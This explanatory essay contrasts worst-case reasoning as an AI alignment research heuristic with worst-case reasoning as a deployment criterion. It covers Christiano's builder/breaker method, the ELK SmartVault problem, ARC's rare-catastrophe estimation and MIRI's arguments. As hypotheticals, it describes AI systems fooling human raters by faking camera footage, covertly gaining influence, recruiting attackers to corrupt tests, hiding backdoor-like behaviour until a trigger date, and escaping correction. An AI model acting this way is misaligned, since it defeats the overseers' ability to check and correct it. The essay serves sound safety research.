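# Worst-case thinking in AI safety: as a research method and as a condition for deployment

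## Two uses of the phrase "worst case"

Worst-case reasoning means judging a plan, design or rule by how it fares if the unknown facts turn out as badly as they plausibly could. Cryptographers work this way, and computer scientists have built a large body of mathematics on it. In AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, people use the name for two different things. Some researchers assume the worst while looking for ways to train AI, because a method that works under the worst assumption should also work under milder ones. Other people hold that nobody should deploy a powerful AI system (or, in some versions, even train one) until its developers have shown that it would stay safe in the worst case. The research method implies no particular level of risk, and someone can accept it while rejecting the rule about deployment, or the reverse.

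### Worst case and average case

The vocabulary comes from the study of algorithms. Suppose that a system A will meet many situations, and write L(A, z) for its loss in situation z, meaning how badly it does there. There are two common ways of boiling all these losses down to a single number:

Worst-case loss of A = the maximum, over all situations z, of L(A, z)

Average-case loss of A = the sum, over all situations z, of p(z) × L(A, z)

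The worst-case figure is the largest loss that A suffers in any situation. The average-case figure is the expected loss, which weights each situation z by its probability p(z), so computing it requires a probability distribution over situations. Computing the worst case requires only knowing which situations count as possible, although this is hard to determine for AI.

*Distributional Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2020) uses the sorting algorithm QuickSort as an example. QuickSort picks one entry as a "pivot", moves the smaller entries in front of it and the larger ones behind it, and then sorts each part the same way. A common version always picks the first entry. This works well on a shuffled list, because the pivot usually falls somewhere in the middle and both parts are much shorter than the whole. But if the list is already in order, the first entry is the smallest, so one part is empty and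 the other is only one entry shorter than the whole. With 1,000 entries, a shuffled list takes about 11,000 comparisons on average and a sorted one takes 499,500. As the list length n increases, the running time grows like n log n on shuffled lists and like n² on sorted ones.

Which of these numbers matters to a user depends on the user's lists. If one list in ten is already sorted, the average is about 60,000 comparisons, and an estimate based only on shuffled lists would be too low by a factor of more than five. MergeSort, a different algorithm, takes time proportional to n log n whatever the order of the list, so its users don't need to know how their lists are ordered. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, counts this among the main benefits of a good worst-case guarantee.

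The worst case can also mislead. The simplex method, a procedure from the 1940s for optimizing a quantity under linear constraints, routinely handles problems with millions of variables. Yet in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed artificial problems on which its running time grows exponentially. Anyone judging by the worst case alone would choose the ellipsoid method, which has a far better guarantee but is much less competitive in practice. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives comparing networks as a similar example. A computer can quickly tell whether almost any two networks have the same structure, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to run in polynomial time on every pair.

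Roughgarden therefore grades worst-case analysis separately for each purpose it might have. As a prediction of how an algorithm will perform, it is accurate only where performance varies little from input to input, and for many harder problems it is far too gloomy. As a way of ranking algorithms it is middling. As a spur to invention he calls it a "tremendously useful brainstorming organizer", one that has led researchers to thousands of new algorithms, many of them practical. This seems to me the most useful thing the theory of algorithms has to offer here,

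 since the same pessimistic assumption can be excellent for finding new methods and poor as a forecast. Roughgarden adds that worst-case analysis carries an implicit "Murphy's Law" picture of the world, in which an adversary who knows the algorithm picks the input, and he finds that picture rather paranoid outside security applications. Whether a powerful AI belongs with the security applications is a large part of the dispute about it.

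### Misalignment and risk estimates

People in this debate care most about AI causing a catastrophe, and the cause they mostly discuss is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the field's stock example, in which an AI wants many paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish. The future is then a compromise between these aims, and if the AI systems are much more competent than humans, it may be nearly all paperclips. Christiano reserves the term "egregious misalignment" for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction.

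A risk estimate is a person's stated probability of a catastrophe from AI, which people in the field often call "P(doom)". The number means little without the outcome, the period it covers and the date of the estimate. A 10% chance that AI kills most people by 2100 and a 10% chance that humans lose control of AI by 2030 are very different claims. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that many prominent alignment researchers put P(doom) substantially below 50%. His remark is rough evidence because he gave neither an outcome nor a period, but it suggests that in 2021 many people who assumed the worst case in their work did not expect it to happen.

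### A research heuristic and a deployment criterion

Christiano set out the research use in *My research methodology* (2021). Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts nobody yet knows, such as what neural networks learn, how they generalize and how they change as they get larger. He wants a method that works however those facts turn out. So he rules out a method as soon as he can tell one plausible failure story, a concrete account of how it could lead to egregious misalignment, and then looks for a better method. This is a research heuristic for choosing problems and rejecting methods.

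Shlegeris compares the attitude to that of a cryptographer who designs a private messaging system on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message. The cryptographer can agree that eavesdropping is unusual and still keep the assumption, because a system that defeats a constant eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening. It hardly matters whether the assumption is true, because it is useful for making the problem simple and the solution general.

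A deployment criterion is a condition that an AI system must meet before anyone may release or use it. A worst-case criterion requires worst-case assurance, which is evidence or argument that the system stays safe in every plausible circumstance, not just typical ones. Its supporters often appeal to the "security mindset", a term that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky borrowed from computer security and uses to mean demanding a positive argument that a system cannot fail.

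| | Research heuristic | Worst-case deployment criterion |
|---|---|---|
| What people are judging | A proposed method | A particular system |
| What counts as failing | One plausible failure story | Lack of assurance that the system is safe in every plausible circumstance |
| What follows from failing | More research | No deployment |
| What it implies about probability | Nothing beyond the failure being plausible | No specific number, though it is hard to defend if the risk is negligible |

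The two uses differ in what counts as failing, and so they put the burden of proof in opposite places. A researcher using the heuristic keeps a method until somebody finds a failure story, while under the deployment criterion a system stays switched off until somebody makes the case that it is safe. Suppose ten capable people spend a year attacking a method and find no failure story. Christiano would consider this very good news, and he writes that the next step is to implement the method and see how it works in practice. A supporter of the deployment criterion could reply that the search doesn't prove that no failure exists.

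In practice the gap is a little narrower. Christiano expects even an unrefuted method to need a great deal of applied work after the theory, and thinks experiments could still reveal failures nobody anticipated. He thinks the best available result would be some convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a failure story, rather than a literal proof of safety. Two people could share his research method and still disagree about whether that evidence is enough to justify deployment.

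Neither use of "worst case" is an estimate of risk, but the deployment criterion depends more on how likely disaster is. A researcher who rejects a method on paper loses some research time, so a remote possibility of failure can be reason enough. Keeping a useful system out of use means losing whatever good it would have done, which is hard to justify if the chance of disaster is put at one in a billion. Supporters of the deployment criterion therefore usually believe that the danger is considerable, and they have to argue for that belief separately.

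### A flaw with a probability of 2%

Suppose researchers propose a new training method, and someone spots a possible flaw that everyone agrees has a 2% probability of being real. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that if the flaw is real, deploying a system trained this way would certainly cause a catastrophe, and that nothing else can go wrong. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, and no catastrophe as a loss of 0.

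A researcher who follows the heuristic rejects the method and goes back to work. The 2% figure barely affects the decision, which would be the same at 20%, because all that matters is that the failure story is plausible.

A worst-case deployment criterion does not allow the developer to use the system. The flaw is among the plausible circumstances, so the largest loss is 1, and the developer cannot give the assurance that the criterion requires.

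Under a criterion based on expected risk, the verdict instead depends on how much risk the rule tolerates. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02, or 2%, so the developer may go ahead if the tolerance is 5% but not if it is 0.1%.

People who agree on all the facts can therefore reach opposite decisions, or reach the same decision for different reasons. The person with the 0.1% tolerance and the person with the worst-case criterion both forbid deployment here. If later evidence lowered the probability of the flaw to 0.05%, the first person would allow deployment, but the second would still forbid it for as long as the flaw remained plausible.

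The example also shows that we can infer little about a researcher's risk estimate from their rejection of a method. If other safeguards would catch nine out of ten real flaws before they did any damage, the chance of catastrophe from deploying the system falls to 0.2%. The researcher can believe this and still consistently reject the method.

Real positions are less clear-cut than these. Yudkowsky, who is about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AI that did some decisive engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing over a billion people. That is a very high tolerance for expected risk, though many readers associate him with demands for certainty. An expected-risk rule also requires someone to supply the 2%, and for now such figures are mostly personal judgement. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano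 founded, now hopes to estimate quantities such as the probability of catastrophic failure from the structure that a model acquires in training.

### A five-step scale

How bad a possibility must a researcher take seriously? In the discussion under *My research methodology*, a commenter proposed a scale of five attitudes, which differ in what it takes to be satisfied with an alignment scheme:

1. Naive: there is a story about how the scheme works.
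2. Typical-case: people have tried hard to think of ways the scheme could fail, and failure does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. Worst-case: people have tried hard and cannot think of any plausible way for it to fail.
4. Ordinary paranoia: people have tried hard and cannot think of any logically and physically possible way for it to fail.
5. Security mindset: in addition, someone can write out an argument that the scheme will not fail, from fairly concrete premises that are free of value-laden concepts and each highly likely to be true.

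The last two names echo *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue about secure software from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. The commenter guessed that many AI labs would in practice be naive, and that the better labs with large safety teams would reach the typical-case attitude. The commenter also guessed that Christiano's method was the worst-case one and that MIRI advocated the security mindset.

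The flaw with a 2% probability passes the typical-case test, since failure is far from the most likely outcome, but it fails the worst-case test. The typical-case test would pass even a scheme with a 40% chance of failing, so the two tests are far apart despite being neighbours on the scale. Even the top of the scale falls short of certainty. If an argument has ten independent premises, each 98% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 82%.

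The commenter also asked what "plausible" means, pointing out that a loose standard would turn Christiano's method into ordinary paranoia, while a strict one would move it back towards the typical case. Christiano replied that he did not see the worst-case attitude and ordinary paranoia as very different. He wrote that they lie on a spectrum with no need for a firm line, and that the most plausible remaining failure can become less and less plausible over time, until it is obviously completely implausible. Elsewhere in the discussion he said that he set a low bar, counting a story as plausible until someone shows that it is not.

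He treated the security mindset as a further step in the same direction. After trying for a while to find a failure story, a researcher can start asking why failure stories seem impossible and try to write an argument that none can exist. But he also expected empirical work to replace more of this kind of theory the further researchers go in this direction.

His answer is reasonable for research, where a vague boundary does little harm because one can spend another week on a borderline story and see. It is much harder to accept for a deployment criterion, because a regulator or a company has to say yes or no to a particular system by a particular date. It is also unclear which of these decisions the scale is about. Being "satisfied" with a scheme might mean being ready to stop looking for a better one, or being ready to run it. The commenter's guesses about the labs seem to concern what they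 would accept in practice, whereas the guess about Christiano concerns what he aims for in his research. A lab could consistently adopt the worst-case attitude when choosing research projects and the typical-case attitude when releasing products, which would put it in two places on the scale.

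## Assuming the worst in order to find methods that hold up

In *My research methodology*, Christiano suggests that requiring a method to work in the worst case could make research easier, provided such a method is possible. He admits that this is a much higher bar and that meeting it may be impossible. But it lets researchers get through many ideas quickly, because thinking of one way for a method to fail usually takes less time than working out how it would actually behave. They can also spend much of their time on simple or extreme toy cases, because a method that has to work everywhere has to work there too. And a method that survives such a wide range of imagined failures has a good chance of working later, even if nobody can say today what future AI will look like or how quickly it will arrive.

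In 2021 Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks as if it works, meaning that nobody can tell a plausible story of how it fails. We can infer little from this forecast about research about the chance of a catastrophe, since companies might ignore such a strategy, or the search might fail and AI might turn out fine anyway because the bad cases never arise. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, so he wanted people to do theoretical and empirical work in parallel. Even if the theory succeeded, it would stop short of literal proof, and he expected the applied work after it to cost orders of magnitude more.

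### Proposing a method and breaking it

The work starts from a "benchmark", a plain way of training a capable AI without special precautions. A proposed replacement has to avoid egregious misalignment. It also has to be competitive, meaning it performs about as well as the benchmark and costs little more, because otherwise developers would have a strong reason to keep using the benchmark. A proposal is ruled out if there is even one plausible story in which it fails either requirement.

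Christiano's simplest example is training on human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras. Its developers train one model to predict what the cameras would show after a given series of actions, and another to predict how highly people would rate that video. The AI then searches for the actions with the best predicted rating. In the failure story, the first model becomes more accurate about the world than the raters are. Under some plans, the AI would gain influence in ways no rater would notice, and use it to make the cameras show a fake scene. A fake scene can look better than any real future, so the search picks one of these plans.

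Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. Seeing no contradiction between the story and what he knew about the world was enough for him to reject the method.

The next step is to add detail about how the AI would fool the raters and why this would raise its rating. For example, the AI's job might be to design a computing cluster. It could change some configuration files, which opens a security hole that no human understands, and send an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. The attacker could then corrupt the tests that measure the cluster's performance. Filling in such details can show that a vague story never made sense, or that it relies on something strange about the world.

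One of Christiano's own stories failed in this way. It was about "imitative generalization", a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that also lets them predict the data well. The hope is that people with such a model could tell whether someone had hacked the cameras. In the story, the search arrives at a model made only of atoms, from which one could read off the camera data directly. Adding facts about how the atoms relate to ordinary objects would make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out, and people could not use the model to answer the questions they cared about. Christiano then noticed that the story was impossible as told, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the method could still fail in a weaker version of the story, where the model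 uses concepts that are lower-level than human ones, or alien but simpler. He found no contradiction in that version and went back to improving or replacing the method.

When a failure story holds up and nobody can think of a better method, the researcher can add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. Christiano's example is the "strategy-stealing assumption", which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence. A method that needs this assumption is less general, but the assumption is explicit, so other people can argue about it. Another option is to combine the failure stories into an account of why alignment might be impossible. Christiano regards this as a second way to succeed, since it would show where the fundamental difficulty lies.

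Klee and Minty could write down their bad inputs for the simplex method exactly, but nobody can fully specify a story about a future AI, because too much is happening in the world. Christiano accepts that this gives theorists of algorithms a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. He replies that researchers can often make the important parts of a story exact, for example by specifying the rules an imagined AI uses to draw conclusions and the order in which it applies them.

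### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents this way of working as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder says what the AI should ideally learn in that situation, and the breaker describes something bad that it could learn instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. If the argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another scenario; otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy.

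They play the game with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI operates the building's many devices and, as in the human feedback example, chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of its plans are too complicated for people to follow. It might choose a plan in which a thief takes the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To predict that video correctly, the predictive model's computation must contain, in some form, the information that the camera will stop showing the real room. Information that the model uses but does not output is called its latent knowledge. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is to train an additional part, called the reporter, that uses the model's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

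The difficulty is that training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" puts what the model has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and answers with that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
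|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after secretly tampering with the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

The obvious strategy, training the reporter on cases that people understand, doesn't guarantee that it will answer honestly in harder ones. Christiano and his co-authors find it plausible at first sight that it would, since translating what the model already represents may be the most natural way to answer. But people can confidently label only cases like those in the top two rows of the table, where the honest reporter and the human simulator agree, so both get the same score in training. If labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces them.

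To make the counterexample concrete, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the AI and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are webs of variables linked by probabilities. The AI's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human's has a single variable for where the diamond is. They acknowledge that real neural networks are much messier, but argue that an AI could reason this way without breaking any law of logic or physics, so a worst-case strategy must not fail if it does, however unlikely that is.

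The builder can try to get better labels. Suppose a human operator runs the vault, tries to fool a human observer, and then labels the video truthfully. The vault's camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits one, but the observer checks only three others and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the label wrong, while a direct translator gets it right. The breaker replies with a better simulator, one that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. In effect, it imitates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses, so it does as well in training as the translator. It fails later, when the AI attacks the camera using some fact about transistors that no human knows.

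The builder next proposes that AI assistants do science and teach people such facts, so that operators can stage and label much more sophisticated attacks. The breaker assumes that several proposals for making such assistants trustworthy succeed, but offers another counterexample. Gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than anything resembling science would need. For example, training a system to predict how proteins fold could take much less computation than training one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. If so, assistants that explained everything the SmartVault model had learned would need too much computation to be competitive, and assistants that stayed within a competitive budget would leave some attacks that people did not understand.

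Better labels keep running into this gap, so the builder turns to the reporter's internal workings. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only something like a dictionary, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. But the dictionary may have to grow with the AI, while the simulator's complexity depends only on the human. Suppose the simulator has a complexity of 1,000 units, and the dictionary has 100 for a small predictive model and 5,000 for an enormous one. The penalty then favours the honest translator for the small model but the dishonest simulator for the enormous model, which people would most need to question.

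A penalty on computing time did better. The predictive model has already computed much of what is going on, and a translator may be able to reuse that work, while a simulator has to reason from scratch. The breaker can still imagine training data on which the simulator's reasoning takes little computation, but Christiano and his co-authors could not rule out a clever dataset that would give the translator a decisive advantage, and they left the question for further research. So the game does not always end with a decisive counterexample, and a strategy that fails can still contribute something useful.

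The counterexamples are not forecasts. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* described the problem as unsolved in the worst case and added that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". The simple strategy of training on easy questions might work perfectly well. People often mistake a breaker's counterexample for a prediction. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* uses the example of "wireheading", in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal. The post says the point is that reward signals alone cannot rule this out, though a reader of the alignment literature could easily conclude that researchers confidently expect it.

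ARC cared about cases that might never arise because a strategy that works for AI at about human level could stop working soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning and too little time to develop another. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the outlook.

### The prize contest

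In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder. It evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Another winner, Jacob Hilton, is now ARC's vice president of research. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and given 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The awards totalled $274,000.

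The prizes went to promising ideas, which did not have to solve the problem. ARC had said it would publish summaries of the proposals with counterexamples. In a later review under the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, one reader wrote that ELK was, as far as they knew, still an open problem. A contest entrant wrote there that most of the value had come from seeing the builder-breaker method in action. The contest is decent evidence that the method helps people generate and criticize ideas quickly, as worst-case analysis did for algorithm designers. It is much weaker evidence that the ideas lead towards a method that works.

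### From answering questions to estimating catastrophes

By 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the ELK report. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* instead centres on "heuristic explanations", accounts of why a neural network behaves as it does that are precise enough for a computer to use but less strict than a mathematical proof. ARC hoped to use them to detect when a network produces a good-looking output for an unusual reason, such as somebody tampering with the camera, and to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to show up in testing.

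The second use has since become the main line of work. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple training scheme. Let M be the AI model and D a probability distribution over the inputs x that it receives. A detector C examines each output and gives 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. Then

Probability of catastrophe = the expected value of C(M(x)) when x comes from D

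One process adjusts D to make this number as large as possible, and so searches for the situations where the model behaves worst. At the same time, training adjusts M to make the number as small as possible.

One weakness of the scheme is that a clever enough model could fool the detector. Another is that running the model many times and counting the catastrophes, the obvious way to estimate their probability, works badly when they are rare. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If people then use the model a hundred million times a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day.

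Understanding the model's structure could help. In ARC's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold together. Each has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is therefore

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating this probability directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. But the second method is accurate only if the conditions are independent. If some hidden cause always made them occur together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

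ARC keeps the pessimism of the original method in its rule for estimates, which is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles behaviour someone has examined. The rule applies to the whole network and to every part of it. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests that its average output is 0. Somebody tries a hundred inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. ARC would want an estimate of about 0.0001, which counts the hundred known outputs as 1 and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest until someone can explain the pattern.

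That looks unreasonable in ordinary statistics, but it makes more sense if the network may behave well only while people are testing it. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests with earlier dates would never reveal the problem, but an explanation of how the model works might.

As of 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to watch a network during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. An algorithm would use these records to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and developers would keep training the model until the estimate was acceptably small. ARC wants to watch the training because the finished network may be too hard to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and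 outputs, and inspecting a finished network would fail if it were scrambled like that. The records need not make sense to a human, and might be as large as the network. If producing them took as much computation as training the network, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

Much of this does not exist yet. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of certain simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into them. The researcher who set out the 2026 plan wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that type. ARC has also spent little time recently on what the model should be aligned to. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, argues that the procedure has to leave things out, because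 explaining everything in a network would take too much capacity. Yet it must reliably explain any scheming, even though scheming makes no difference to performance in training. In a 2026 comment, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that most of the post's questions now had clearer and bolder answers, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

Christiano, who has also returned to ARC and now leads it, divides the plan into two bets in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which for neural networks means training them. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His 2021 estimate of 25–50% is not directly comparable,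 because it concerned any strategy without a plausible failure story and had no such deadline.

### Why a worst-case method ends in a probability

It may seem inconsistent to reject every method that has a plausible failure story and then settle for a small probability of catastrophe. The explanation is that the worst case and the probability apply to different unknowns. ARC does not know what kind of network training will produce, and it wants an estimator that works whatever the answer is. The probability concerns the inputs that a particular network will receive. In the simplest terms, the aim is this:

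For every network that training could produce, the estimate is close to that network's true probability of catastrophe.

The words "for every network" make this a worst-case requirement, even though "probability of catastrophe" is itself an average over inputs. If a network fails 2% of the time, an estimate of 2% is correct, although the network is dangerous. An estimate of one in a billion for the same network would mean the estimator had failed, and a plausible story about how that could happen is a reason to improve it. The builder-breaker game can therefore continue, with the breaker now looking for cases where the estimator fails.

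ARC's formal version is more modest. Its matching sampling principle holds that for every setting of a network's parameters, there is a reasonably short explanation that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same amount of time. ARC averages the error over randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation of limited length could not prepare the estimator for every question an opponent might pick. The principle is still worst-case over parameter settings, which is a strong requirement. ARC noted in the 2024 account that the approach needs every possible behaviour of a network to have an explanation, and that an exception could be an obstacle to the whole programme.

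In 2026, ARC justified being suspicious of the network but relaxed about its inputs by arguing that gradient descent has heavily optimized the network to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized the rest of the world in that way. This is a case of adversarial selection, in which some process actively searches for whatever gets past a safeguard. Analyzing a network's weights can't reveal how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so somebody has to measure that, and ordinary samples are good enough. There are exceptions, such as attackers who deliberately plant misleading data. The scheme from 2025 also searches for dangerous inputs instead of relying only on typical ones.

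The method does not define "acceptably small". ARC's work could eventually replace personal judgement in estimating risk, but somebody else would have to choose how much risk to tolerate.

### A contorted corner of the possible solutions

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges on its home page that its approach may completely miss strategies that make use of important structure in realistic machine learning models, but says the approach lets researchers consider lots of ideas quickly.

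Commenting on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a user called TurnTrout argued that the game makes people assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and have lost touch with the real problem. Suppose developers first train an AI to imitate people and then reward it for approaching diamonds. A breaker points out that the AI might learn to care about the reward process instead of the diamonds, so the builder abandons simple reward training and starts designing something elaborate. TurnTrout would rather ask under what conditions the AI would learn the wrong thing. The first few rewards might strengthen a concept of diamonds that the AI already has, and leave little pressure for it to start caring about the reward process. Researchers could study this today by looking inside networks as they learn, so even a large uncertainty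 about it is a poor reason to abandon the simplest approach.

The post's author replied that the game lets a builder make exactly this argument, or run the experiment. The game can also handle probabilities. If a builder's plan needs at least one of several coins to come up heads, a breaker can object that they might all come up tails. With ten coins the probability of this is about 0.1%, which may be too high when the stakes are extreme, but with a billion coins it is negligible. TurnTrout then accepted that the criticism was aimed at the game as people seemed to play it, not at the ideal version.

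This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because a research method affects the world only through how people use it. The two still disagreed about evidence. The post's author doubted that observing present systems could justify much confidence about far more capable ones, and compared this to judging the landscape beyond the next hill by inspecting this side of it. For someone who shares that doubt, the experiments TurnTrout proposed can't justify keeping the simple approach, so working on paper loses less by comparison. But someone who expects AI systems to change more gradually would consider it a serious mistake to throw out a simple method because of an untested story.

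In 2021, Christiano answered a related complaint, that his failure stories involve networks far simpler than real ones. He had not seen any alignment method that works because a network is complicated, so he doubted that a method that fails for simple reasoning would succeed for complex reasoning. This is a fair challenge to critics, but it does not fully answer the worry on ARC's home page. A method might depend on some regularity in how real networks learn, and researchers who reject the method because of a toy example would never find that regularity. Christiano's advice to pursue theory and experiments in parallel is the better answer, since it leaves other people free to test what ARC rejects. Rejecting methods on toy examples would be much harder to defend if the whole field worked as ARC does.

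The experiments so far give some support to both sides. ARC tested ways of estimating how likely rare outputs are in small language models, and reported in 2024 that the method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than simple sampling but not better than red-teaming, which means searching directly for inputs that trigger the rare behaviour. ARC points out that red-teaming fails in some theoretical cases, though a critic could answer that these are the kind of cases TurnTrout objected to. The current agenda is at least easier to test than a collection of failure stories, because researchers can check whether an estimator beats sampling. Christiano wrote in 2026 that if ARC's bet fails, it has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

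## The case for requiring assurance before a system is built or deployed

The best-known defenders of the deployment criterion are Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI. They argue that once an AI is powerful enough, its developers can no longer make it safe by finding its faults in use and correcting them, as engineers have done with most other technologies. Whoever runs such a system therefore needs a good reason, before running it, to believe that it won't cause a catastrophe. Part of this argument comes from computer security.

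### The security mindset

In the dialogue MIRI published in 2017, a security professional called Coral explains to a philanthropist called Amber why secure software is so much harder to write than software that merely works. Suppose a program takes in one kilobyte at a time, and 10¹⁰⁰ of the about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. If a billion random inputs arrive every second, the first failure should take around 10²²⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. But someone who understands the program may be able to work out one of the bad inputs directly.

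Coral adds that the danger comes from optimization, whether or not there is an enemy. Optimization here means any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes and so pushes the program into states its designers never imagined. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the lesson applies to AI. A powerful AI that searches for effective plans will consider options that people would not have, and its search may find the cases in which a safeguard fails, even if those cases are extremely rare.

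Yudkowsky divides the right attitude into an easier and a harder half. The easier half, "ordinary paranoia", consists of imagining attacks and blocking them. In his example, a programmer who worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords might hide the file, then encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else, so that a thief has to steal two things instead of one. Hiding seven keys in seven places might add little protection, because an attacker who finds two of them has probably discovered a way to read the whole disk. If the attacker had an independent 10% chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million, but the true chance might be close to 10%.

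The harder half is to stop relying on the assumption that nobody can read the file. The computer can store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still can't log in. Coral would also hide the file, but only as a second line of defence.

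Coral calls the reasoning behind such a design a "safety story", and wants it to rest on few assumptions, each a plain fact about the world. "The attacker will fail to guess the password" doesn't qualify, because it just restates the hope. Coral instead assumes that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (roughly, 2⁵⁰ equally likely possibilities) and that no attacker makes more than a trillion guesses. The limit on guesses rests on simpler facts. If the system accepts one guess per second on each connection, and an attacker keeps up fewer than 300,000 connections for less than a month, the total stays below about 780 billion. Even a trillion guesses would have only about a 0.09% chance of finding a given password. The story doesn't rule out a correct guess, but it makes clear which facts the low probability depends on.

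Yudkowsky also gives an AI example, from a discussion of how to measure the progress of a self-improving AI in case a breakthrough came overnight with nobody watching. The other person thought an AI was unlikely to gain power that fast. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess the speed. The developers could make the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer had checked it, which would be safe at any speed as long as the suspension worked. Similarly, they could let the AI use only methods an operator had approved, so that safety would not depend on an operator noticing a bad method in time to forbid it.

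This is still advice about design, and someone could follow it even if they considered an overnight breakthrough extremely unlikely. Making it a condition for running an AI at all requires the further claim that nobody will get a second chance.

### The first attempt that matters

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. They can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot learn from a mistake that kills them. He thinks humanity would work out how to align such an AI within a hundred years if it had unlimited retries. For example, if each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would rise from 30% with one attempt to 97% with ten.

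MIRI's *The Problem* applies the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence with anything like the present understanding of AI would lead to human extinction. MIRI wrote *The Problem* independently of the book and first posted it in February 2025, but the central argument is much the same. In numbered form, it is roughly this:

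1. Developers are on course to build an AI that could kill or permanently disempower humanity.
2. If that AI turns out to be misaligned, nobody will be able to undo the damage and try again.
3. Tests on weaker systems, or on the same system while it has no real chance of taking over, cannot reliably show what it will do when it has one.
4. Without assurance, the chance of such a catastrophe is too high to justify having the AI sooner.
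5. With present methods, the AI will very probably be misaligned.
6. If one developer holds back, others will build the AI anyway.

Conclusion: nobody should build such an AI until there is a good argument, made in advance, that it will not cause a catastrophe.

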